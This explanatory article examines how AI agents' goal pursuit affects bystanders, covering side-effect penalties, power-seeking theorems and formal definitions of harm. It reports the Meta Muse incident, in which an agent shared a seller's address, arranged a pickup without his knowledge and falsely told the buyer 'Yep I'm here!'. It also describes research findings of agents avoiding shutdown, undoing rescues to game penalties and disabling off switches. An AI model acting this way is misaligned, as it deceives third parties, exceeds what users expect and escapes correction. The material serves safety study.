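# How AI Agents' Goal Pursuit Affects the Welfare and Agency of Others in Shared Environments

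## Agents, principals and bystanders: the background

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as sending messages, buying things, editing files or steering a robot, with little supervision at each step. Today's consumer agents run on the same large language models as chatbots, but in a loop, so they can keep working while the user is away. They work in places that other people share, such as an inbox, a marketplace or a kitchen. An agent's actions there affect how well things go for those people and what they can do.

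In September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched that month, deal with the buyers. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, reported for the Associated Press that Muse accepted an offer, gave out Robb's home address and agreed to a pickup, all without his knowledge. Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, described a screenshot that shows the timing. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 in the evening and sent several messages. At 9:27 Muse answered from Robb's account, "Yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse told Robb about all of it late that night.

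Robb was the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The buyer was a bystander, someone affected by an agent who is not its principal and did not ask for its help. The word is a little odd for a man who was a party to the sale, but he had no say over Muse and could not change its settings.

Both men lost some welfare, which is how well things go for someone. The buyer made a trip for nothing, and Robb got a bad rating. The incident also affected their agency, which is a person's ability to choose and to bring about what they choose. Robb had no choice about whether a stranger should come to his building that night. The buyer could still leave, but he spent his last eleven minutes there after receiving a false message that made waiting seem sensible. One kind of loss can occur without the other. If Robb had been at home, the sale would have gone through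 and everyone might have been content, but Robb would still have had no part in deciding on the visit.

The harm was small, and Robb and the buyer made amends, but Robb told the Associated Press that it could have been far worse if a stranger had turned up at the home of someone more vulnerable. Agents can also affect people who take no part in a transaction. In the same report, Veronica Rivera, who works on security and privacy at Georgia Tech, pointed out that an agent with access to its user's inbox also reads messages from friends and family, whether or not they agreed to it. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto added that a user can withdraw access later but cannot take back data that the agent has already seen.

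People disputed from the start whether Muse had exceeded its permissions. David Singleton, an executive on the Muse team, wrote that in similar reports Meta had consistently found that Muse followed direct instructions and asked for permission correctly. Robb replied that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer had arrived. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, judged at the time that the screenshots were not enough to settle the dispute. The facts were clearer by October. Robb had chosen an "always allow" setting for Marketplace messages, and according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026), that setting covered a reply template containing his address. Meta's review found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb had assumed that permission to answer enquiries did not include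 permission to invite a buyer over. Meta admitted an error on a different listing, where Muse had apparently offered to go $100 below Robb's minimum price.

More approval prompts would not have fully solved the problem. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives worried people would begin to approve by reflex if they had to approve every small action, so they designed Muse to ask about sensitive steps and let authorised, low-risk ones proceed. The argument over settings also concerns only Robb and Meta. The buyer had granted no permission and still wasted his evening, so even a perfect record of what the principal allowed would not settle how the agent should have treated him.

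### States, rewards and value functions

Researchers who want to describe precisely how an agent affected someone usually start with a model called a Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment. In each state the agent takes an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. Each step brings a reward, a number the designer uses to score how good or bad the step was for the task. A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state. Some states are terminal, meaning the agent can never leave them and receives no further reward there.

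Later rewards count for less than early ones. The model multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. The value function then gives the total reward that someone can expect from a given state onward. For a policy π and a state *s* it is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, r_{t+k+1} \,\middle|\, s_t = s\right],$$

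where $r_{t+k+1}$ is the reward that follows after *k* further steps and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over everything that might happen under the policy.

A hypothetical agent is selling a keyboard on a seller's behalf and has received an offer. It earns a reward of 10 for a completed sale and nothing otherwise, and its discount factor γ is 0.9. If it accepts at once, the buyer comes at the next step, and the sale succeeds only if the seller is at home. Asking the seller first takes one more step but makes the sale certain. If the seller is at home 95 percent of the time, accepting at once has a value of 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 8.55, while asking first has a value of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The agent does better by not asking whenever the seller is at home more than 90 percent of the time.

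Suppose the buyer's own value function assigns 4 to getting the keyboard and −20 to a wasted trip. If the agent accepts at once, his value is 0.9 × (0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 20) = 2.52. If it asks first, his value is 0.81 × 4 = 3.24. The agent's best policy, accepting at once, therefore leaves him worse off. This requires neither malice nor malfunction, because the agent's reward has no term for the buyer. Neither calculation includes the seller's wish to decide who comes to his door.

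Formal work on this subject generally defines a person's welfare as the reward that person can expect to collect. This convention lets a designer compare an agent's effects on different people on a single scale, but the agent can't observe people's rewards directly. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) therefore gives the agent a finite list of value functions that the people around it might have, with a probability for each. It also treats those people as part of the environment, with fixed policies. The model therefore doesn't cover people who change their behavior as they learn, such as a buyer who distrusts every message on Marketplace after one bad evening.

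### From balanced answers to shared kitchens

A list of possible value functions is one way to allow for people wanting different things. The broader problem, making an AI system fit the differing values of many people instead of one set of values, is called pluralistic alignment. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) gave the field its usual terms: Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. It was written with question-answering language models in mind.

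Suppose that people ask a chatbot whether their city should close its centre to cars, and that 60 percent of the residents are in favour. An Overton-pluralistic model sets out every reasonable position on the closure, either as a set of replies or in one reply that brings them together. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public treats as legitimate. A steerable model takes on a perspective when someone asks for it, and answers as a shopkeeper or a cyclist would. A distributional model reproduces the split, so that about 60 percent of its answers over many askings favour closure. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) writes this last condition as

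$$P_M(y \mid x, g) \approx P_H(y \mid x, g),$$

where the left side is the probability that the model gives answer *y* to question *x*, the right side is how often people give it, and *g* is the group whose answers serve as the reference.

Each form has a weakness, even in conversation. Someone has to draw the Overton window, and Sorensen and colleagues warned that a badly drawn one produces false balance. A steerable model may change its answer on request and still misrepresent the shopkeepers, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* calls for fidelity to the perspective, not just a different output. In *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) ask which population a model should match, and note that a faithful copy of existing opinion can also copy the inequalities that shaped it.

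*Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, a University of Washington thesis, found that the standard tuning that teaches models to follow instructions also makes them harder to steer towards subjective judgements, worse at matching distributions and prone to repeat one answer when many are valid. As a remedy, it proposes Spectrum Tuning, a training method that uses data from more than 40 datasets and improves several forms of pluralism as well as instruction-following.

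All of this concerns sets of answers, but *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) argues that a user sees only one reply at a time, and that each reply depends on what the user has just said. A model can therefore cover the whole range of opinion across its users and still drop every disagreement as soon as a user pushes back.

The gap is wider for agents, because acting commits them to one option. Muse could have fairly summarized the case for and against giving a buyer the address, but it still had to either send the address or not. Steerability would not have helped the buyer either, since an agent can follow its principal's wishes exactly and still send someone on a wasted trip. And if three in ten sellers would readily give out their address, an agent that did so in three out of ten sales would match the population but be of no use to the sellers whose preference it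 went against.

An agent could show its principal the options before it acts, which would bring some of Overton pluralism into planning. This would be worthwhile, but only the principal would see the options, and reviewing them would take the time and attention that Meta's executives were trying to save.

Ratto and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the way agents keep track of what has happened, use tools, hand parts of a job to other components and act over many steps. Pluralistic alignment therefore has to cover when an agent uses a tool, how it resolves a conflict and when it brings a human back in, as well as what it says. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) adds that agents often represent several parties at once, and that competition can push agents towards bad behaviour. It also describes an alternative to searching for a single target, in which different stakeholders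 each set their own. This suits chatbots, because two users can receive different answers without either being worse off, but it helps much less where people share one physical thing.

Alamdari and colleagues give an example of this kind. A robot chef works in the kitchen of a university dormitory, where students will cook after it. It should clean up, leave some milk if others are likely to need it, and keep allergens away from the food of students who could fall ill. Offering a balanced range of views about the milk would not be enough, because the robot must either leave some for the next student or use it up.

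### Agency in the service of welfare

For systems like the chef, Alamdari and colleagues (2024) defined a pluralistically well-aligned agent as one that should pursue its goals in a way that contributes, directly or indirectly, to maximising the welfare of everyone concerned. Where other people's welfare depends on achieving their own goals, the agent should also try to protect their agency "in service of the social welfare of the collective".

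Under this definition, the agent keeps its own task, such as cooking, and has no duty to conform to other people's preferences or to social norms. Norms are treated as useful tools or by-products. For example, the robot wipes the counter because the next cook needs it, and a house rule about counters helps the robot identify that need. Alamdari and colleagues offer the definition as a starting point and say that their work does not resolve how to define pluralistic alignment for agents. They give reward formulas from their 2022 paper as an example of how an agent might come to meet the definition. These formulas add other people's expected future reward to the agent's own.

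The definition changes what the agent does in the invented keyboard sale. An agent that adds the buyer's value to its own gets 8.55 + 2.52 = 11.07 for accepting at once and 8.1 + 3.24 = 11.34 for asking first, so it asks. The buyer is better off, and the seller gets to decide who visits him.

However, the seller gets that choice only because of the numbers in this example. If the buyer loses 10 instead of 20 from a wasted trip, his value when the agent accepts at once rises to 2.97, the total becomes 11.52, and the agent stops asking, even though nothing about the seller has changed. The definition treats agency as a means to the group's welfare, so the agent protects people's ability to choose only as far as their choices raise that welfare.

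The definition has two defenses. First, a seller who hates surprises loses welfare when a stranger arrives unannounced, and a designer who knew this would include that loss in the sum. Second, and more importantly, an agent is usually unsure what other people want, so leaving them free to choose is a good way to serve them. Alamdari and colleagues assume this kind of uncertainty. But this second reason for asking the seller weakens as the agent gets better at predicting the seller's answer. Someone who thinks the decision about his own front door is his to make is claiming autonomy, not welfare, and will not accept a good enough prediction as a substitute for his decision.

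## When an agent's action counts as harming or helping someone

The keyboard agent in the invented sale left the buyer worse off because its reward had no term for him. Dario Amodei and colleagues described the general problem in 2016, in a passage quoted in *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021). They wrote that an objective that covers one aspect of a large environment "may implicitly express indifference over other aspects of the environment". An agent that optimises such an objective will give up anything outside it for even a tiny gain on the task.

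An agent's indifference to others does damage mainly when resources are scarce. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which makes it harder for the rest of the team to meet. The assistant has no aim concerning the team, but there aren't enough rooms for everyone. A reserved room becomes free again after the meeting, but other losses are permanent. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a factory robot that breaks an expensive machine because its designers specified the wrong reward. The designers can quickly correct the reward, but the machine can no longer be used.

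Agents may also take things from others because having many options is useful for almost any goal. This claim has the most mathematical support, but people often overstate what the mathematics proves.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Several researchers had argued informally that a highly intelligent agent would seek resources and power whatever its final goal. Sceptics answered that this reads human drives into machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned the argument into a theorem about Markov decision processes. They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure it at a state *s*, they take many reward functions *R*, work out how much an optimal policy could collect from *s* under each, and average:

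$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[V^{*}_{R}(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of reward functions, and $V^{*}_{R}$ is the value of the best policy for *R*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can't control. The factor in front keeps POWER finite as γ approaches 1. Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and that an agent stuck in a state keeps collecting that state's reward. An agent permanently stuck in one state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. If it can still choose between two such states, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws.

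The proof works by counting. For example, an agent can turn left into one final state, or right towards a fork that leads to two others. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. In four of the six, the best state is on the right, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward turns right in those cases. The theorem generalises this to any choice where the long-run outcomes on one side include a copy of those on the other. For any reward function, among all the versions made by swapping which states get which rewards, at least as many favour the larger side as favour the smaller one.

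Being switched off normally leads to a single state in which nothing further happens, so it usually leaves an agent fewer possible outcomes than staying on. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Pac-Man that keeps the game's rules of movement but replaces its score with arbitrary rewards. For most of those rewards, the best policy still avoids the ghosts, because death leads to one "game over" screen while survival leaves thousands of outcomes open.

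The result applies to optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes fully, but trained systems are rarely optimal. "Most" here means counting every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although designers choose rewards with some care. The tendency also has exceptions. In one small environment in the paper's appendix, the action that leads to more POWER has only a one-third probability of being optimal. Turner and colleagues state that they have not proved superintelligent systems will seek power.

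The theorem concerns only the agent's own options. The paper that proves it conjectures that agents which give heavy weight to the future will tend to accumulate resources in ways that leave others with less, but it leaves open the formal question of when power-seeking policies disempower anyone else. The conjecture holds only if the agent and the other people need the same scarce thing. A kitchen robot can widen its options by learning a new recipe, which takes nothing from anyone. It can also widen them by hiding the last of the milk for later use, but that leaves a housemate with fewer options. To tell these cases apart, we have to know what the housemate lost, which always depends on the alternative we compare against.

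### Four baselines and a glass of milk

The baseline is the alternative course of events with which we compare an agent's effect. Suppose a kitchen robot starts work at 8:00 with orders to make pancakes. At 8:10, it pours the last glass of milk into the batter. A housemate would have drunk that milk at 9:10.

| Baseline | What the actual kitchen is compared with | Effect at 8:10 | Effect at 9:30 |
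|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The kitchen as it was at 8:00 | A glass of milk is missing | A glass of milk is still missing |
| Inaction | The kitchen if the robot had done nothing all morning | A glass of milk is missing | The carton is empty either way, but the housemate has gone without |
| Stepwise inaction | The kitchen if the robot had skipped only its latest action | A glass of milk is missing | None, since the milk was already gone |
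| Reference policy | The kitchen if some other, stated policy had been in charge | Depends on that policy | Depends on that policy |

The initial state works as a baseline when nothing but the agent changes the environment. But in a shared kitchen, the housemate would have used up the milk by 9:30 even if the robot had stood still. A robot penalized for every change from how the kitchen was at 8:00 therefore does best by keeping the milk from the housemate. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, called this interference and produced it in a gridworld, a simple simulated environment made of squares. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. With two of the three penalties they tested, agents that used the initial-state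 baseline took the dish off.

The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the housemate drinks the milk in the baseline too, but it creates a different one. Suppose someone has left the milk on the counter, where it would go sour, and the robot earns a reward for putting it in the fridge. Fresh milk then counts as a departure from the baseline, so the robot can collect its reward and end the penalty by putting the milk back on the counter. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. In their version, under several forms of the penalty, agents lifted a vase off a conveyor belt, took the reward and put the vase back to be smashed.

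Stepwise inaction compares each action only with doing nothing at that step. The robot is penalized once for each change, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by undoing a rescue. But this comparison can miss delayed effects. If the robot leaves the fridge door open, the milk is still fresh a minute later, and by the time it sours, the baseline already includes sour milk, so the robot isn't penalized for it. Designers therefore simulate some way into the future what would follow from acting and from doing nothing, and compare the results.

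Even with this correction, the stepwise baseline gives the robot no reason to make amends. If the robot borrowed a glass of milk from a neighbour at 8:30, the housemate would lose nothing, and under the inaction baseline the penalty would end. The stepwise baseline already treats the empty carton as normal, and a penalty on every kind of change would even count the borrowed milk as a new disturbance. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) shows the same fault with an agent that has to open a door to leave the house. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalised for the expected breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no incentive to close it. The paper recommends going back to the baseline of inaction from the start. However, neither inaction baseline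 distinguishes undoing a rescue, which is bad, from undoing a loss, which is good.

Doing nothing can also be a poor standard. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, so an agent judged against that standard gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. They suggest "following the road" as a better default, but note that such defaults are hard to define for all tasks at once.

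Following the road is a reference policy, which can be any policy the designer chooses. Yang and colleagues, for example, use one that acts at random. In the kitchen example, the choice of reference policy determines whether the robot harmed the housemate. The robot counts as depriving her of a glass of milk if the reference robot makes its pancakes with water, but not if the reference robot uses whatever is in the fridge, even though her morning is the same either way. Krakovna and colleagues meant their baseline policy to represent what happens by default, whether or not that is safe or effective, and left open how to choose it.

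### Penalties that measure the agent's own abilities

A baseline supplies two states to compare, and a designer still has to measure how far apart they are. In the general scheme of Krakovna and colleagues, the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $s'$ is the baseline state, *d* is the distance and β determines how much the penalty counts. With a suitable β, an agent will break eggs to make an omelette but won't break a vase to save a few steps.

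Early methods penalised an agent if it could no longer get back to the baseline state. This is too crude, because the first irreversible step already brings the maximum penalty, and an agent that has broken one vase can break a hundred more at no extra cost. Relative reachability, the remedy from 2018, looks at every state *y* and averages how much harder the agent has made it to get there:

$$d(x;\,x') = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{y} \max\{0,\; R(x';\,y) - R(x;\,y)\}.$$

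Here $x$ is the current state, $x'$ is the baseline state, $N$ is the number of states, and $R(x; y)$ is the reachability of $y$ from $x$. Reachability equals 1 if the agent is already at $y$, decreases with the number of steps needed to get there, and is 0 if no route exists. In one gridworld, the agent has to move a box out of its way. Pushing the box into a corner makes more states unreachable than pushing it to the side, so an agent with this penalty pushes it to the side, even though that path is slightly longer.

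Attainable utility preservation, the method of *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer adds a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, R_2, \ldots$, and the agent receives

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\sum_i \left|Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}.$$

$Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could collect for auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and acted optimally afterwards, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The auxiliary goals need not resemble anything people want. Turner and colleagues generated them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in a test environment. They take this as evidence that an agent's ability to reach one goal tends to correlate with its ability to reach others.

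The future-task reward of 2020 starts from the thought that side effects matter because someone may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. It gives the agent a bonus for still being able to do so:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^{*}(s).$$

*F*(*i*) is the probability that task *i* comes next, $V_i^{*}(s)$ is how well the agent could do it from state *s*, and *D*(*s*) is 1 once the current task is over and 1 − γ before that. This bonus alone would reward an agent for taking food away from a person who is eating it, because eating the food makes future tasks that involve it impossible. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate a second agent that has followed the baseline policy to state *s*′, and give credit for a task only to the extent that both agents could achieve it. In a world without chance, this means replacing $V_i^{*}(s)$ with the smaller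 of $V_i^{*}(s)$ and $V_i^{*}(s')$. They prove that in such a world no policy then earns a larger bonus than the baseline policy, so the bonus gives the agent no reason to interfere.

All three formulas measure the acting agent's own reachable states, attainable goals or future tasks. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues mainly criticized the earlier work for this. The measures protect other people where their interests overlap with the agent's, since a broken machine is as useless to the workers as to the robot. They fail where the robot can do what the people around it can't. If the robot locks the larder with a code that only it knows, it loses almost nothing by any of these measures because it can still open the door, but everyone else in the house loses access to the food. Likewise, a robot that can fetch more milk in ten minutes hardly reduces its own options by using the last glass, but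 the housemate may have to leave for work before then.

Yang and colleagues add that a state can remain accessible to a bystander even if the bystander's own actions don't affect whether it comes about. If the robot decides each morning who gets milk, the housemate might get a glass every day without having any say in the decision.

Measuring the agent's own abilities also causes problems when its effects are good. Attainable utility preservation penalises every change in what the agent can attain, including gains. A robot that brings home two extra cartons can make more dishes than before, so it is penalised for an errand that everyone in the house welcomes. Turner and colleagues penalised gains because an agent that expects to be switched off could hide to increase what it can attain, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. The 2018 experiments support their reasoning.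 Under the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for decreases disabled their off switch, while agents penalised for any change left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that such a penalty also hinders desirable change.

A gain in other people's welfare is usually not a warning sign, though a gain in the agent's own abilities can be. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also quote Amodei and colleagues, who wrote, "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." Avoiding side effects was only a proxy for avoiding harm to others. One of the rewards in *Be Considerate* therefore penalises only negative change, measured in other people's expected reward.

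### The counterfactual account of harm

Under the counterfactual comparative account, a long-standing definition in philosophy, an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it, and benefits her if she would have been worse off. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes this as the most widely accepted definition. It amounts to applying the inaction baseline to the person's welfare. The robot harmed the housemate because she would have had her milk if the robot had left it alone.

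The account has well-known counterexamples. The philosopher Ben Bradley found them so damaging that in 2012 he called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it with better-behaved notions. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) addresses the two problems he considered most serious.

One problem for the counterfactual account is pre-emption. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so on this account the heart attack did him no harm. The same problem arises in the kitchen if a guest would have come down at 8:30 and drunk the milk had the robot not used it. The housemate would have gone without either way, so the account implies that the robot did not harm her, even though it used her milk. Nor did the guest harm her, since he never touched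 the milk.

The other problem is omission. Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him, even though Batman only failed to do him a favour. This would be a serious defect in a rule for AI agents. A capable agent could always do more for the people nearby, so if every missed favour were a harm, it could not avoid harming people.

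Some philosophers define harm as causing a bad state, such as pain, disease or death, without comparing it to what would otherwise have happened. Richens and colleagues object that a thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings harms her, even though keeping half the winnings is not a bad state. They also point out that "causing" needs a definition, and that the usual formal definitions also rely on counterfactuals.

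### Harm compared with a default action

Richens and colleagues keep the comparison, but let the modeller choose what to compare with. Their measure uses a default action $\bar{a}$, which need not be inaction. If the agent took action *a* in circumstances *x* and the outcome was *y*, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^{*}} P\left(Y_{\bar{a}}=y^{*} \mid a,x,y\right)\, \max\{0,\; U(\bar{a},x,y^{*}) - U(a,x,y)\}.$$

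*U* is the affected person's utility. The formula weights each outcome *y*\* that the default action might have led to by its probability given what actually happened, and counts only the outcomes in which the person would have been better off. The benefit *b* is calculated the same way, but counts only the outcomes in which she would have been worse off. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals the action's expected utility minus the default's.

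The default determines whether an omission counts as harm. A friend who keeps his golf clubs instead of giving them away does no harm, because keeping them is the default between friends. If he is a shop clerk and the customer has already paid for the clubs, the default is to hand them over, so keeping them is a harm.

Separating harm from benefit can also distinguish actions that have the same expected utility. For example, half of the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. One treatment cures 60 percent and has no effect on the rest, so 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80 percent survive. Another cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. The survival rate is the same, but half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have recovered without it. Compared with no treatment, the first treatment has an expected harm of 0 and an expected benefit of 0.3, while the second has an expected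 harm of 0.1 and an expected benefit of 0.4. Richens and colleagues observe that doctors prefer the first. An agent will also prefer it if the agent maximises *U* − λ*h*, where λ is its aversion to harm. With λ = 1, the second treatment's score falls from 0.8 to 0.7, while the first's stays at 0.8.

Avoiding harm differs from being cautious in general. In another example from the same paper, Alice has $80 in the stock market, and her AI assistant can scale the investment up or down, cancel it, or make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, and with even slight risk aversion it reduces or cancels the investment, because it treats the market's swings as if it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm never lowers her expected return and can still act to benefit her.

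Richens and colleagues applied this approach to a model of how patients respond to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to clinical trial data. Compared with the dose that had the largest average effect, a slightly lower dose reduced expected harm by 90 percent and the average effect by only 2 percent.

They also prove a more general result. Call an objective factual if it scores only actions, circumstances and outcomes, and ignores what would have happened otherwise. If the person's welfare depends to some extent on outcomes and there are at least two alternatives to the default, then for every factual objective there is some environment where the agent, even after retraining, can choose an action that does more harm than another action at least as good for the person in expectation. The theorem does not show how common such environments are, but it applies to more than drug trials.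 A reward that adds up other people's expected future reward is factual, so it would score the two treatments equally.

To handle pre-emption, Richens and colleagues measure harm along a chosen causal path. In the kitchen example, this means ignoring that the robot, by using the milk, kept the guest from drinking it. The housemate would then have had her glass if the robot had not used the milk, so the robot harmed her directly. Richens and colleagues don't think this calculation is always right. In one of their cases, a thief steals $1 from Bob and thereby prevents another thief from stealing $2. In another, someone shoots Bob dead to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, yet most people would say the thief harmed Bob, and many would hesitate to say the shooter did. In their view, whether someone harmed Bob depends on whether the question is about direct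 or total harm.

### Harm compared with a default level of welfare

Beckers and colleagues wanted one definition for all such cases. In theirs, an action harms a person if the outcome leaves her below a default level of utility and the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. The harm is strict if, in addition, the alternative would not have left her even worse off.

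Whether an action counts as harm depends mostly on the word "caused", which has a technical meaning here. To test whether an action caused an outcome, we imagine the alternative action and may hold other facts as they actually were. The guest did not in fact drink the milk. If we hold that fixed and remove the robot's action, the milk is still there at 9:10. The robot therefore caused the loss, and if the housemate's default is to have her glass, it harmed her. Batman's heart attack counts as harmful in the same way, because the cannonball did not in fact kill him.

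The default level determines when an omission counts as harm. Batman does not harm Robin by failing to give him golf clubs, because Robin has no claim to them and so does not fall below his default without them. He would fall below it if Batman were a professional golfer who had bought Robin, his caddy, a new set every season and then stopped. Beckers and colleagues similarly argue that not tipping a waiter harms him in the United States but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip.

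The paper's main example is an autonomous car that encounters a stationary vehicle on a motorway. If alerted, Bob, the driver, would have ten seconds to take over, but the car will hit the vehicle in eight. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Bob's utility is 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the vehicle, and the default is 1. The manufacturer compares steering into the fence with doing nothing. Under the definition, the car harmed Bob because it caused his injury, but the harm was not strict because doing nothing would have been worse. Bob maintains that the car had a third option, which was to alert him so that he could swerve to safety, and compared with that the harm was strict. The definition doesn't settle who is right, but it shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which options the car had.

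Beckers and colleagues criticise the formula of Richens and colleagues with the example of a doctor who follows clinical guidelines in prescribing a medicine, and whose patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula gives zero harm, though the doctor plainly harmed the patient. Beckers and colleagues also object that choosing causal paths case by case gives the modeller too much freedom. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition counts some harmless actions as harmful, that nobody can compute it except in simple models, and that it could not handle a continuous quantity such as a drug dose.

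The definition based on a default action suits an agent choosing between actions, because it provides an expected amount of harm in advance. The definition based on a default level of welfare is better when people argue afterwards about what happened to a particular person, because under it, a well-meant action that followed every rule can still count as harm.

Either way, someone has to choose the default, and it usually depends on what people are entitled to expect. If the housemate bought the milk for herself, she is entitled to it. If the house rule is that whoever gets up first may finish the carton, she isn't, and the robot has only failed to do her a favour. The Muse case raises the same issue. If Muse had stayed silent at 9:27, the buyer might have waited until 9:38 anyway, so the false message may not have left him worse off than silence would have. If Muse had told him that Robb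 was out, he could have gone home at once. If a buyer is entitled to expect a true answer about whether the seller is at home, Muse's reply harmed him.

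## Rewarding an agent for the future welfare of others

Any rule against harming a buyer or a housemate needs an estimate of how well things will go for them. The side-effect penalties of 2018 to 2020 did not include one, because they measured only what the agent could still do. In a 2021 preprint and a 2022 conference paper, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues included other people's expected future reward in the agent's own reward.

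In their approach, only the robot learns, and everyone else behaves as before. They chose not to treat this as a teamwork problem because, they argue, a robot can't make people cooperate with it consistently, and some people won't cooperate at all.

### A bonus at the end of the task

In this method, the agent works alone until it reaches a terminal state, and then people use whatever it has left behind. A household robot that works while the residents are out comes close to this.

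The designer supplies the set $\mathcal{V}$ of possible value functions, with their probabilities $P(V)$, and the agent applies them to the state in which it stops. The set might hold one function for each of six housemates, or six guesses about a single housemate, and the method works the same way in both cases. The agent then trains on a modified reward:

$$r_{\text{value}}(s,a,s') = \begin{cases}\alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is not terminal}\\[2pt] \alpha_1\, r_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2\, F(\mathcal{V},P,s') & \text{if } s' \text{ is terminal.}\end{cases}$$

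Here $r_1$ is the reward for the agent's own task, $s'$ is the state that its action leads to, and *F* scores the state the agent leaves to others. The caring coefficients $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are the weights on the agent's own reward and on everyone else's. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ the agent is indifferent to other people, and with $\alpha_1 = 0$ it ignores its own task reward. Although the agent receives *F* only at the end, *F* affects the whole policy because the agent learns to avoid any earlier step that would lower it.

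Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues give three definitions of *F*:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{expected:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s')\\
\text{worst case:}\quad & \textstyle\min_{V:\,P(V)>0} V(s')\\
\text{penalise negative change:}\quad & \textstyle\sum_{V} P(V)\, \min\{V(s'),\, V(s_0)\}
\end{aligned}$$

$s_0$ is the agent's starting state. In the last version, the agent loses reward if it leaves people worse off than they were at the start, but gains none by leaving them better off.

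In their gridworld example, six agents take turns playing with a doll. Each enters by its own door, plays, and leaves by the same door, receiving a reward of −1 per step. Agent 1 is the learner, with $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 10$. With no bonus, it leaves with the doll. With the expected version of the bonus, it leaves the doll as close as possible to most of the others. With the worst-case version, it minimises the doll's distance from the agent furthest from it. When penalised for negative change, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving the doll would make things worse for agent 6.

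Suppose three people will come for the doll through doors at 0, 2 and 10 metres along a corridor. The doll starts at 8 metres, and each person's value is minus the distance from their door to the doll. This simplified example ignores the robot's own effort.

| Where the robot leaves the doll | Distances | Expected | Worst case | Penalise negative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 metres (no move) | 8, 6, 2 | −5.3 | −8 | **−5.3** |
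| 5 metres | 5, 3, 5 | −4.3 | **−5** | −6.3 |
| 2 metres | 2, 0, 8 | **−3.3** | −8 | −7.3 |

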